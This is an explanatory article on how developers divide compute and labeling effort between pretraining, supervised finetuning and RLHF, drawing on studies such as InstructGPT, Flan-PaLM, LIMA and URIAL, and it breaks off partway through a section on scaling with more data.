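# How to divide effort between pretraining, supervised finetuning and RLHF when building instruction-following language models

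## What are pretraining, supervised finetuning and RLHF, and what does each use up?

An instruction-following language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, takes a request in ordinary language and writes a response. The first stage of building one is pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word) across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the base model further on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

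Pretraining uses up text and computing power. SFT needs people, or another model, to write answers, and RLHF needs someone to judge answers. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

### One prompt through three models

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and RLHF. One prompt asked what type of soil suits a cactus. The base model produced a single sentence describing sandy soil as suitable. The SFT version specified a well-drained sandy loam with a pH of 6.5 to 7.5 and recommended plenty of compost or manure. The RLHF version repeated nearly all of that and added advice on watering (letting the soil dry out first) and sunlight.

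On a standard set of 805 instructions, an automatic judge built on GPT-4 compared each version with a much stronger reference model. The base model won 1.1% of the comparisons, the SFT version 9.4% and the RLHF version 20.6%. These figures should be read with caution because the preferences used for RLHF came from language models imitating people, and the judge was also a language model. Average output length also tripled after SFT and grew again after RLHF, so part of the gain may reflect a preference for longer answers. The extra training didn't remove manure from the model's answer, whereas the dataset's reference answer recommends a mineral mix of sand and perlite with peat moss or coconut coir.

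The base model answered the cactus prompt, but a base model may not answer at all. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It produced a list of similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is poor evidence that GPT-3 lacked facts about the moon landing, because such a request could easily appear in a list of exercises on a web page, and more exercises would then be a reasonable continuation. Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that base models have since become more flexible, because developers now use better data mixtures and add mid-training, a late part of pretraining on selected text.

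### Pretraining and SFT share a loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the pretraining loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it rated at 1% adds 4.6. The text supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label anything. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers outside the field, calls this self-supervision and gives it as the reason the method scales. Human effort goes into collecting and filtering instead. Lambert puts typical pretraining runs at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and says that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they train on.

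SFT keeps the formula and changes what it covers. With x now standing for the whole instruction and y for the demonstrated response,

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The model still reads the instruction, but only the response tokens count towards the loss, so it learns to write answers rather than users' questions. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook, *RLHF Book*, lists the other differences from pretraining, most of which make the adjustment gentler. For example, OLMo 2, a fully open model family, used a peak learning rate (the size of each update) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. The chapter also includes a small experiment that trains a one-billion-parameter OLMo base model on human-written demonstrations. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and stops when it has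 finished.

SFT cannot show a model how responses compare. Each demonstration raises the probability of one response, token by token, without indicating which other responses would have been nearly as good or much worse. The RLHF Book treats this as the main difference between SFT and RLHF, which scores whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

### What RLHF adds

RLHF uses preference labels, which are judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Lambert illustrates this with the moon landing again. One response describes the Apollo program and a spacecraft's descent to collect samples. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Both are accurate, but a labeler who remembers that the reader is six picks the second. Picking the better response takes much less work than writing one.

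No one can afford a human judgment for every response a model produces in training, so developers first train a reward model to stand in for the labelers. It is usually a copy of the SFT model, altered to output a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. If labelers preferred response w to response l, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that w wins, and a loss of 0.69. If w scores two points higher, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no natural zero. This is the loss that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used for InstructGPT, the model that made the recipe standard. Their labelers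 ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts and over the model's own responses, is

r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

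Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term penalizes p for moving away from p₀. If p is 100 times as likely as p₀ to write a response, the penalty for that response is 4.6β, where β is set by the developer.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* shows what happens when a language model is optimized too heavily against it. In one example, a 28-year-old's Reddit post asking about taking up gymnastics gets a summary that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model, whose training data contained nothing like this summary, scored it highly, but human labelers did not.

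Although the "H" in RLHF stands for "human", Lambert observes that much of the feedback now comes from AI models, as it did for the cactus answers above. The loss functions are the same for human and AI feedback, but the price of a label is very different.

### DPO: preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, reaches for the same goal by a shorter route. The RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. The best possible model p* gives each response a probability proportional to p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for the reward gives

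r(x, y) = β log [p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss, with the model in training in place of p*, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(w | x) / p₀(w | x)] − β log [p(l | x) / p₀(l | x)] )

DPO trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the SFT model. It needs no separate reward model, and it learns only from response pairs already in the dataset, without generating new ones during training. That makes it much simpler and cheaper to run. Lambert estimates that DPO delivers 80% or more of the final performance, which is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb. But if the model has drifted towards mistakes that appear in none of the stored pairs,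 no label corrects them.

Two studies of how to divide a budget relied mainly on DPO because it takes little compute. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports more than a thousand finetuning runs, and *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to more model sizes. The second paper classifies DPO as "RL", so a result about "the SFT-RL ratio" may involve no reinforcement learning in the sense of the previous section.

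### Verifiable rewards are a different thing

RL with verifiable rewards uses a program to produce the reward for tasks where answers can be checked without asking which one people prefer. The program can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against its tests. Interconnects' *Tülu 3*, a post about the open post-training recipe that gave the method its name in 2024, explains that a scoring step replaces the reward model. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the method famous early in 2025.

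The distinction matters for budgets because much of the recent evidence on "scaling RL" concerns only verifiable rewards. The two methods use the same algorithms but have little else in common. With human feedback, the reward is a learned proxy that the model can exploit as training continues, and Lambert gives over-optimization as the main difficulty. A program that checks answers gives an exact measure of what it checks, so developers can optimize against it much more heavily. The main difficulty with this method is that skill at checkable problems may not carry over to other tasks. There is no such program for the cactus question or for choosing between two accounts of the moon landing. A finding that ten times more RL compute keeps improving mathematics scores therefore doesn't show whether ten times more RLHF would improve everyday answers.

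Training with verifiable rewards needs no preference labels, but someone has to collect or generate problems with known answers or working tests. Many recipes also begin with SFT on a small set of worked solutions, so they still need some demonstrations.

### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A standard estimate for a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on D tokens is

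compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. SFT of the same model on one million demonstrations of 500 tokens each covers 500 million tokens and needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is about 0.003% of the pretraining compute.

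Reinforcement learning takes more compute per example than SFT because the model has to generate its own answers before it can learn from them. With PPO, each token takes about 2N operations to generate, 2N to run through the reward model, 2N to run through the frozen SFT model (for the penalty), and 6N for the update. PPO also trains a second network that predicts the expected reward, which takes another 6N. The total is 18N operations, three times as many as SFT, if all the networks are the same size. But the networks can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues kept their reward model at 6 billion parameters even when training a model of 175 billion, partly to save compute.

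Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for verifiable rewards, drops the second network and compares several answers to the same prompt. This reduces compute to about 10N FLOPs per token but requires more tokens per prompt. Training on eight answers of 500 tokens each takes about 13 times as much compute as SFT on one 500-token demonstration. At that rate, training the 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 problems would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a third more than SFT on a million demonstrations. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, which increases the compute further.

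| Method | What someone must supply | Approximate compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of text, collected and filtered | 6N |
| SFT | Demonstrations, written by people or a teacher model | 6N |
| DPO | Preference labels on stored pairs of responses | 8N |
| RLHF with PPO | Prompts, and preference labels for the reward model | 18N |
| RL with verifiable rewards (GRPO) | Problems with checkable answers | 10N, for each of several answers |

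Reinforcement learning takes more GPU time than these counts would lead you to expect. During reinforcement learning the model writes its responses one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, whereas in SFT it processes a whole demonstration at once. In OpenAI's summarization project, reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, during which the model wrote a million short summaries.

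The estimate also doesn't settle how to split pretraining compute between a bigger model and more text. The usual reference point is the Chinchilla rule, which says that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of pretraining compute. It comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute on far less text. The 8-billion-parameter example used far more text than the rule recommends, at 1,875 tokens per parameter. The same compute could have trained a Chinchilla-optimal model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers exceed the ratio on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run and finetune. The rule covers only pretraining loss and doesn't account for demonstrations or preference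 labels.

### Two questions

A developer's first question is which mix of the stages reaches a given quality at the lowest total cost. FLOPs measure only the compute, so the worked example's very low estimate for SFT leaves out the labor of writing the million demonstrations. Wang and colleagues estimate that the compute for one post-training example costs a few hundredths of a cent at most, while human annotation costs $0.50 to $1. Since the money goes mainly to compute in pretraining and to labor in post-training with human labels, the cheapest mix depends on the prices of both.

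The second is whether a rich supervised dataset can replace a very large pretraining corpus. The million demonstrations hold 500 million tokens, one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining text. Matching that text token for token would take 30 billion demonstrations, which would cost about $15 billion at 50 cents each. At a tenth of a cent each, a price Wang and colleagues use for cheap synthetic annotation, they would cost about $30 million. So the proposal is only realistic if a model learns far more per token from demonstrations than from web pages, or if a teacher model writes most of the demonstrations. But someone has normally already paid to pretrain the teacher model on a web-scale corpus.

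## Why did InstructGPT make human feedback look cheaper than scale?

In January 2022 OpenAI replaced the default GPT-3 models on its API with finetuned versions called InstructGPT. The argument that finetuning is a better investment than scale began with the experiment behind these models. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Finetuning even the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers made, investing more in existing models was at the time "more cost-effective than training larger models".

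### The labelers and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank model answers and write responses to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgments. The labelers they hired agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

| Training set | Prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
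|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts that labelers made up and 88 tokens on prompts from customers. Including those held back for validation, they total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of five novels. There were also fewer distinct tasks than the table suggests, because OpenAI often built several training examples from a single labeler-written instruction by varying the worked examples in the prompt.

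The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and compared answers to the same prompt. The researchers then scored each model by how often labelers preferred its answer to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models tested.

### What the labelers preferred

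At equal size, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, partly because GPT-3 was hard to use. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a prompt so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction. Against GPT-3 with the best prefix they found, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%, so two hours of prompt-writing closed a noticeable part of the gap. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT still beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with the prefix.

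A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the 40 people who had, which suggests that the model had not simply learned those 40 people's tastes. Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which might have favored it, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The improvement also went beyond style. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

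Ouyang and colleagues give the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For the 175-billion-parameter model the figures were:

- pretraining: 3,640
- SFT: 4.9, or 0.13% of pretraining
- reinforcement learning, with pretraining text mixed in: 60, or 1.6% of pretraining

They state that data collection also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but they give no price for it.

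When OpenAI announced the models, it suggested that so little training had such a large effect because finetuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. Training on such a small scale, it argued, can't teach a model much that is new. OpenAI inferred this from the small amounts of compute and data and didn't test it separately. If OpenAI is right, finetuning needed little compute and data because GPT-3 had already learned these abilities in pretraining, which used far more of both.

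### How much of the gain came from RLHF?

The SFT model was clearly better than GPT-3, with or without the prefix, and RLHF improved on it further. InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size in 73% of comparisons.

That figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The SFT model was trained on 12,725 demonstrations, while InstructGPT used those plus rankings on another 33,207 prompts, so it required much more human labor. OpenAI didn't test how well SFT would have done if the labelers had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations. The prompts differed too. Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas customers wrote most of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test used customer prompts, so some of InstructGPT's advantage probably came from training on similar requests.

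According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the models on the API came from a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later disclosed that this method was supervised finetuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had scored 7 out of 7. It produced text-davinci-002, a widely used model of 2022. The successor, text-davinci-003, was the first API model that OpenAI said it had trained with PPO. Many people who admired "RLHF models" that year were therefore using models trained without reinforcement learning.

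After ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, researchers argued about how much RLHF had contributed. Some credited it with most of the jump in quality since GPT-3. Others saw only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and thought that a better base model and a free chat interface explained most of ChatGPT's success. Comparing the two models can't settle the matter, because OpenAI trained different models on different data and may have changed more than the algorithm. The supervised method behind text-davinci-002 also used human ratings to pick its examples. It lacked only a reward model and reinforcement learning, so even a tie between the two models would not have shown that human judgments were worthless. There is fairly good evidence that human judgments of answers helped, but much weaker evidence that they had to be used through PPO.

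More supervised data did not close the gap. OpenAI also finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, such as classifying the sentiment of a film review. It used about 900,000 examples from each, about 70 times the number of its own demonstrations. The FLAN model beat the SFT model in only 30% of comparisons, and the T0 model in only 27%. More training on FLAN was unlikely to help, since the reward model's scores had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

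Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the tasks in academic datasets and the tasks customers requested. Classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets because a program can score them, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on a small set of relevant demonstrations pleased these customers more than training on a very large set of less relevant ones. The LIMA experiment took this idea much further in 2023.

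### Benchmark losses and the pretraining mix

RLHF made the model worse at some tasks. In the table below, all models have 175 billion parameters except the one in the last column, and every prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 tests whether a model can answer questions from a passage and recognize when the passage has no answer. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a description. Higher scores are better on every test.

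| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text | 1.3B, RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

OpenAI's remedy was to keep pretraining the model while it did reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximize became

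RLHF objective + γ × (average of log p(x) over pretraining text x)

The added term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, and γ sets its weight (27.8 in the final models). The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this term. Labelers liked their answers about as much as those of models trained without it, and most of the benchmark losses shrank or disappeared. Scores on translation and DROP did not fully recover. With no worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score stayed at 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

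The researchers also tried a simpler fix, raising β, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference for the penalty. Even at 100 times the usual β, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. The model apparently needed continued training on ordinary text.

This remedy doubled the training time. For each of the 256,000 responses the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text, or about two million in all. If each piece filled the model's context window of roughly 2,000 tokens, next-token prediction on this text would have used about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days counted as reinforcement learning, leaving about 10 for RLHF itself.

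### Flan-PaLM: the same argument without preference labels

Later in 2022, Google also improved a model with little extra compute, using supervised data alone. It finetuned PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on a greatly enlarged version of the FLAN collection to produce Flan-PaLM. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, counts 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets and gives the average improvement over PaLM as 9.4%. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reports that the finetuning used 0.2% of PaLM's pretraining compute.

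The gain appeared on tasks that Google had left out of the finetuning data. The four test suites covered academic exam questions, difficult reasoning problems, multilingual question answering and multilingual school mathematics. Some of the training examples included step-by-step reasoning. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists arithmetic reasoning among the areas that improved.

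These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, where SFT lowered several benchmark scores and models trained on FLAN did badly on customers' requests, because each company did well on the measure closest to its training data. Google trained and tested its models on academic tasks, while OpenAI trained on customer-style requests and tested on customers' requests. Wei and Tay also show that Flan-PaLM follows instructions where PaLM sometimes just repeats the question, but developers can't use a benchmark average to predict how users would rate a model's essays or advertisements.

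Flan-PaLM is also poor evidence for shifting effort from pretraining to finetuning. Google finetuned models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and performance rose with both model size and the number of tasks. Google also improved PaLM with little compute by briefly continuing its pretraining on a mixture of objectives that included restoring corrupted passages. A partly trained PaLM given this extra training matched the finished PaLM at half the compute, saving 4.4 million chip-hours. By comparison, Flan finetuning took only about 18,000 chip-hours. Combining the continued pretraining with Flan finetuning worked better than using either alone.

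### Was finetuning the better buy?

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3 on the requests in OpenAI's test, but their preference didn't measure knowledge or reasoning. The smaller model scored 56 on HellaSwag against GPT-3's 79, and 24 on DROP against 35. It was also slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This made it a reasonable choice for writing advertising copy, but not for working out figures from a long document. Even the largest InstructGPT could still accept a false premise after finetuning. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons.

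The comparison of 65 petaflop/s-days with 3,640 also assumes that pretraining is already done. That makes sense for a company that owns GPT-3 and is deciding what to do next, but not for a developer starting from nothing, who needs a base model before finetuning. For the company, another 65 petaflop/s-days of pretraining would have extended the original run by less than 2%, which could hardly have changed the model as much as finetuning did. But a large gain from the first 2% doesn't imply a large gain from the next 2%. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers saw no benefit from running reinforcement learning beyond 256,000 responses. Developers have since devoted well over 2% of their compute to post-training, but they needed other evidence to justify it.

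GPT-3 was also weaker than its size suggests. It had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by the standard estimate of training compute. That is 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule recommends about 20. A model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would have used the same compute and probably been better. So "more than 100 times the size" exaggerates the advantage that pretraining gave GPT-3 over the small model. A better base model might still have lost, though, because many of GPT-3's failures came from not treating the prompt as a request, and training on more text only partly fixes that.

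For satisfying these customers, a small model with human feedback took far less compute than a large one without it, even counting the small model's pretraining. If OpenAI trained the smaller GPT-3 models on the same 300 billion tokens as the large one, pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter model would have taken about 27 petaflop/s-days, and pretraining the 6-billion-parameter model behind the reward model about 125. Together that is around 4% of what the large GPT-3 took.

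But on the same assumption, the small model was trained on as much text as the large one, about 230 tokens per parameter. OpenAI varied the number of parameters and the finetuning but kept the pretraining corpus the same. Its experiment is evidence that human feedback can make up for a smaller network on everyday requests, but it did not test whether demonstrations can make up for a smaller corpus.

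## How few supervised examples make a model follow instructions?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named and more directly tested OpenAI's suggestion that finetuning brings out abilities a model already has. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of text to use with people. If that is right, a small set of good demonstrations should turn a strong base model into a good assistant, and a developer would gain little by buying many more.

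### LIMA's thousand examples

The researchers, most of them at Meta, finetuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference labels and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose widely varied questions but kept the answers in one helpful tone. From Stack Exchange, for example, they used only highly rated answers and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person.

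Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was better or as good |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of comparisons. Because the rival products had different base models, the table can't show whether RLHF would have improved LIMA. In a more controlled comparison, the workers tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model finetuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 demonstrations written by a language model.

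LIMA's dataset has few examples, but by the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues give, its responses contain about 685,000 tokens, slightly more than all the demonstrations OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. A wikiHow article of 1,800 tokens costs much more to commission than a 38-token answer, unless someone has already written it for free. Zhou and colleagues list the mental effort of constructing such examples as the main limitation of their approach.

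To find out what made the data work, they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6:

- Quality: 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- Diversity: the filtered Stack Exchange data also beat 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too.
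- Quantity: using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

The last result has been the most influential, but it is only as reliable as ChatGPT's grading. If a grader responds mostly to tone and structure, its scores would plateau even if the answers were still becoming more accurate.

Adding a few examples could have a large effect when the first dataset had none of that kind. LIMA's 1,000 examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 multi-turn dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46.

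### Training on answers alone

LIMA shows that few demonstrations are enough, but not what the model learns from them. It might learn to connect requests with suitable answers, or it might only learn what answers look like. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, separated the two by deleting the instructions. They trained on the responses in the LIMA dataset with nothing to show what anyone had asked, so that the loss became

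loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The resulting models still followed instructions. In an automatic comparison with models trained on both instructions and responses, Llama-2-7B trained only on responses won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

Their explanation is that the base model already gives the right answer to a request a higher probability than answers to other requests, but gives other kinds of text a higher probability than any answer. To check this, they took pairs of instructions and compared the probability of the right response with that of the response to the other instruction. The right response had the higher probability in 80.4% of cases for the base Llama-2-7B and 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. If the base model already ranks answers correctly, raising the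 probability of answer-like text in general is enough to make the right answer the most likely output.

The models did not even need answer-like text to follow instructions. Llama-2-7B finetuned only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version, and it would write a recipe or a biography when asked for one. Finetuning on grade-school mathematics gave a 23.7% win rate, but finetuning on chess games did not make the model follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues also reached 24.4% without changing the base model's weights, by adjusting its output with three handwritten rules that made stopping gradually more likely, penalized repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts.

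*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) ran the response-only experiment on four newer base models and three datasets, and also used human judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judges rated 72% to 82% of comparisons between the response-only and instruction-tuned models a tie. They preferred the instruction-tuned answer in 13% to 21% and the response-only answer in 4% to 7%. When training on instructions helped, it often helped the model choose a format that suited the request.

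These base models may have already seen instruction data in pretraining, since developers now often add it and the web contains many chatbot transcripts. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately included any. OLMo's results were close to Llama's, so deliberate inclusion probably doesn't explain them. An and colleagues suggest that models learn the instruction-response pattern from ordinary sources such as Stack Exchange threads. If so, SFT can work with few examples because the pretraining corpus already contains a very large number of questions followed by answers.

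### Replacing SFT with a prompt

If finetuning mostly selects a style, a few examples in the prompt might do the same job without any training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much finetuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, respond to 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and were concentrated near the start of the response.

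This measurement makes the base model look somewhat better than it is, because the base model always continues from text that the chat model wrote, and because a single different token in a long calculation can decide whether the answer is right. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) analyzed reasoning models token by token and concluded that their abilities may be less superficial than chat style.

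Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains rules and three example answers in a friendly, well-organized style. On their own test set, base models with this prompt matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. The result held up less well in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), which tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

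| Base model | With URIAL | Developer's finetuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL's prompt nearly matched finetuning for Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, but fell well behind finetuning for newer models. Adding more examples to the prompt helped only up to about 10 to 30. Part of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. With the same settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 with the prompt.

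The developers' versions were trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT on identical sets, ranging from 3 to 4,000 examples. With good data, the two were almost equal on the first turn of a conversation, but SFT was clearly better on the second, where prompting sometimes did worse than the plain base model. Simply adding two-turn examples to the prompt fixed part of this, raising Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. But a developer who expects multi-turn conversations still gets more from finetuning on those examples than from putting them in every prompt.

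### Copying ChatGPT's style without its ability

If the hypothesis is right that abilities come from pretraining, training a weak base model on a strong model's answers shouldn't make it strong. In early 2023, several open models trained this way seemed to have nearly caught up with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitations by finetuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

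Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, which tests facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it.

| Finetuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
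|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The imitations did learn to present answers like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also produced one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation trained on the most data and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. In response to one question about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

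Gudibande and colleagues found that using larger base models improved the scores much more than adding imitation data did, though even the larger models still trailed ChatGPT. The researchers used size as a stand-in for base-model quality in general and concluded that open-source developers should put their effort into better base models.

The last row of the table is harder to explain this way, because 6,000 targeted examples closed most of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap on that test. The examples may have taught the model some facts. They may also have taught it to state facts it already knew in the format the test requires, which is an exact match with a short answer. This scoring rule may also have exaggerated the decline after chat training, because a chatty answer can score zero even when it contains the right fact.

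### Where more data keeps helping

Tasks with right answers allow a better test of LIMA's plateau. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, finetuned base models on between 100 and 10,000 examples for each of several tasks, as far as the datasets allowed. Scores kept rising, and they followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

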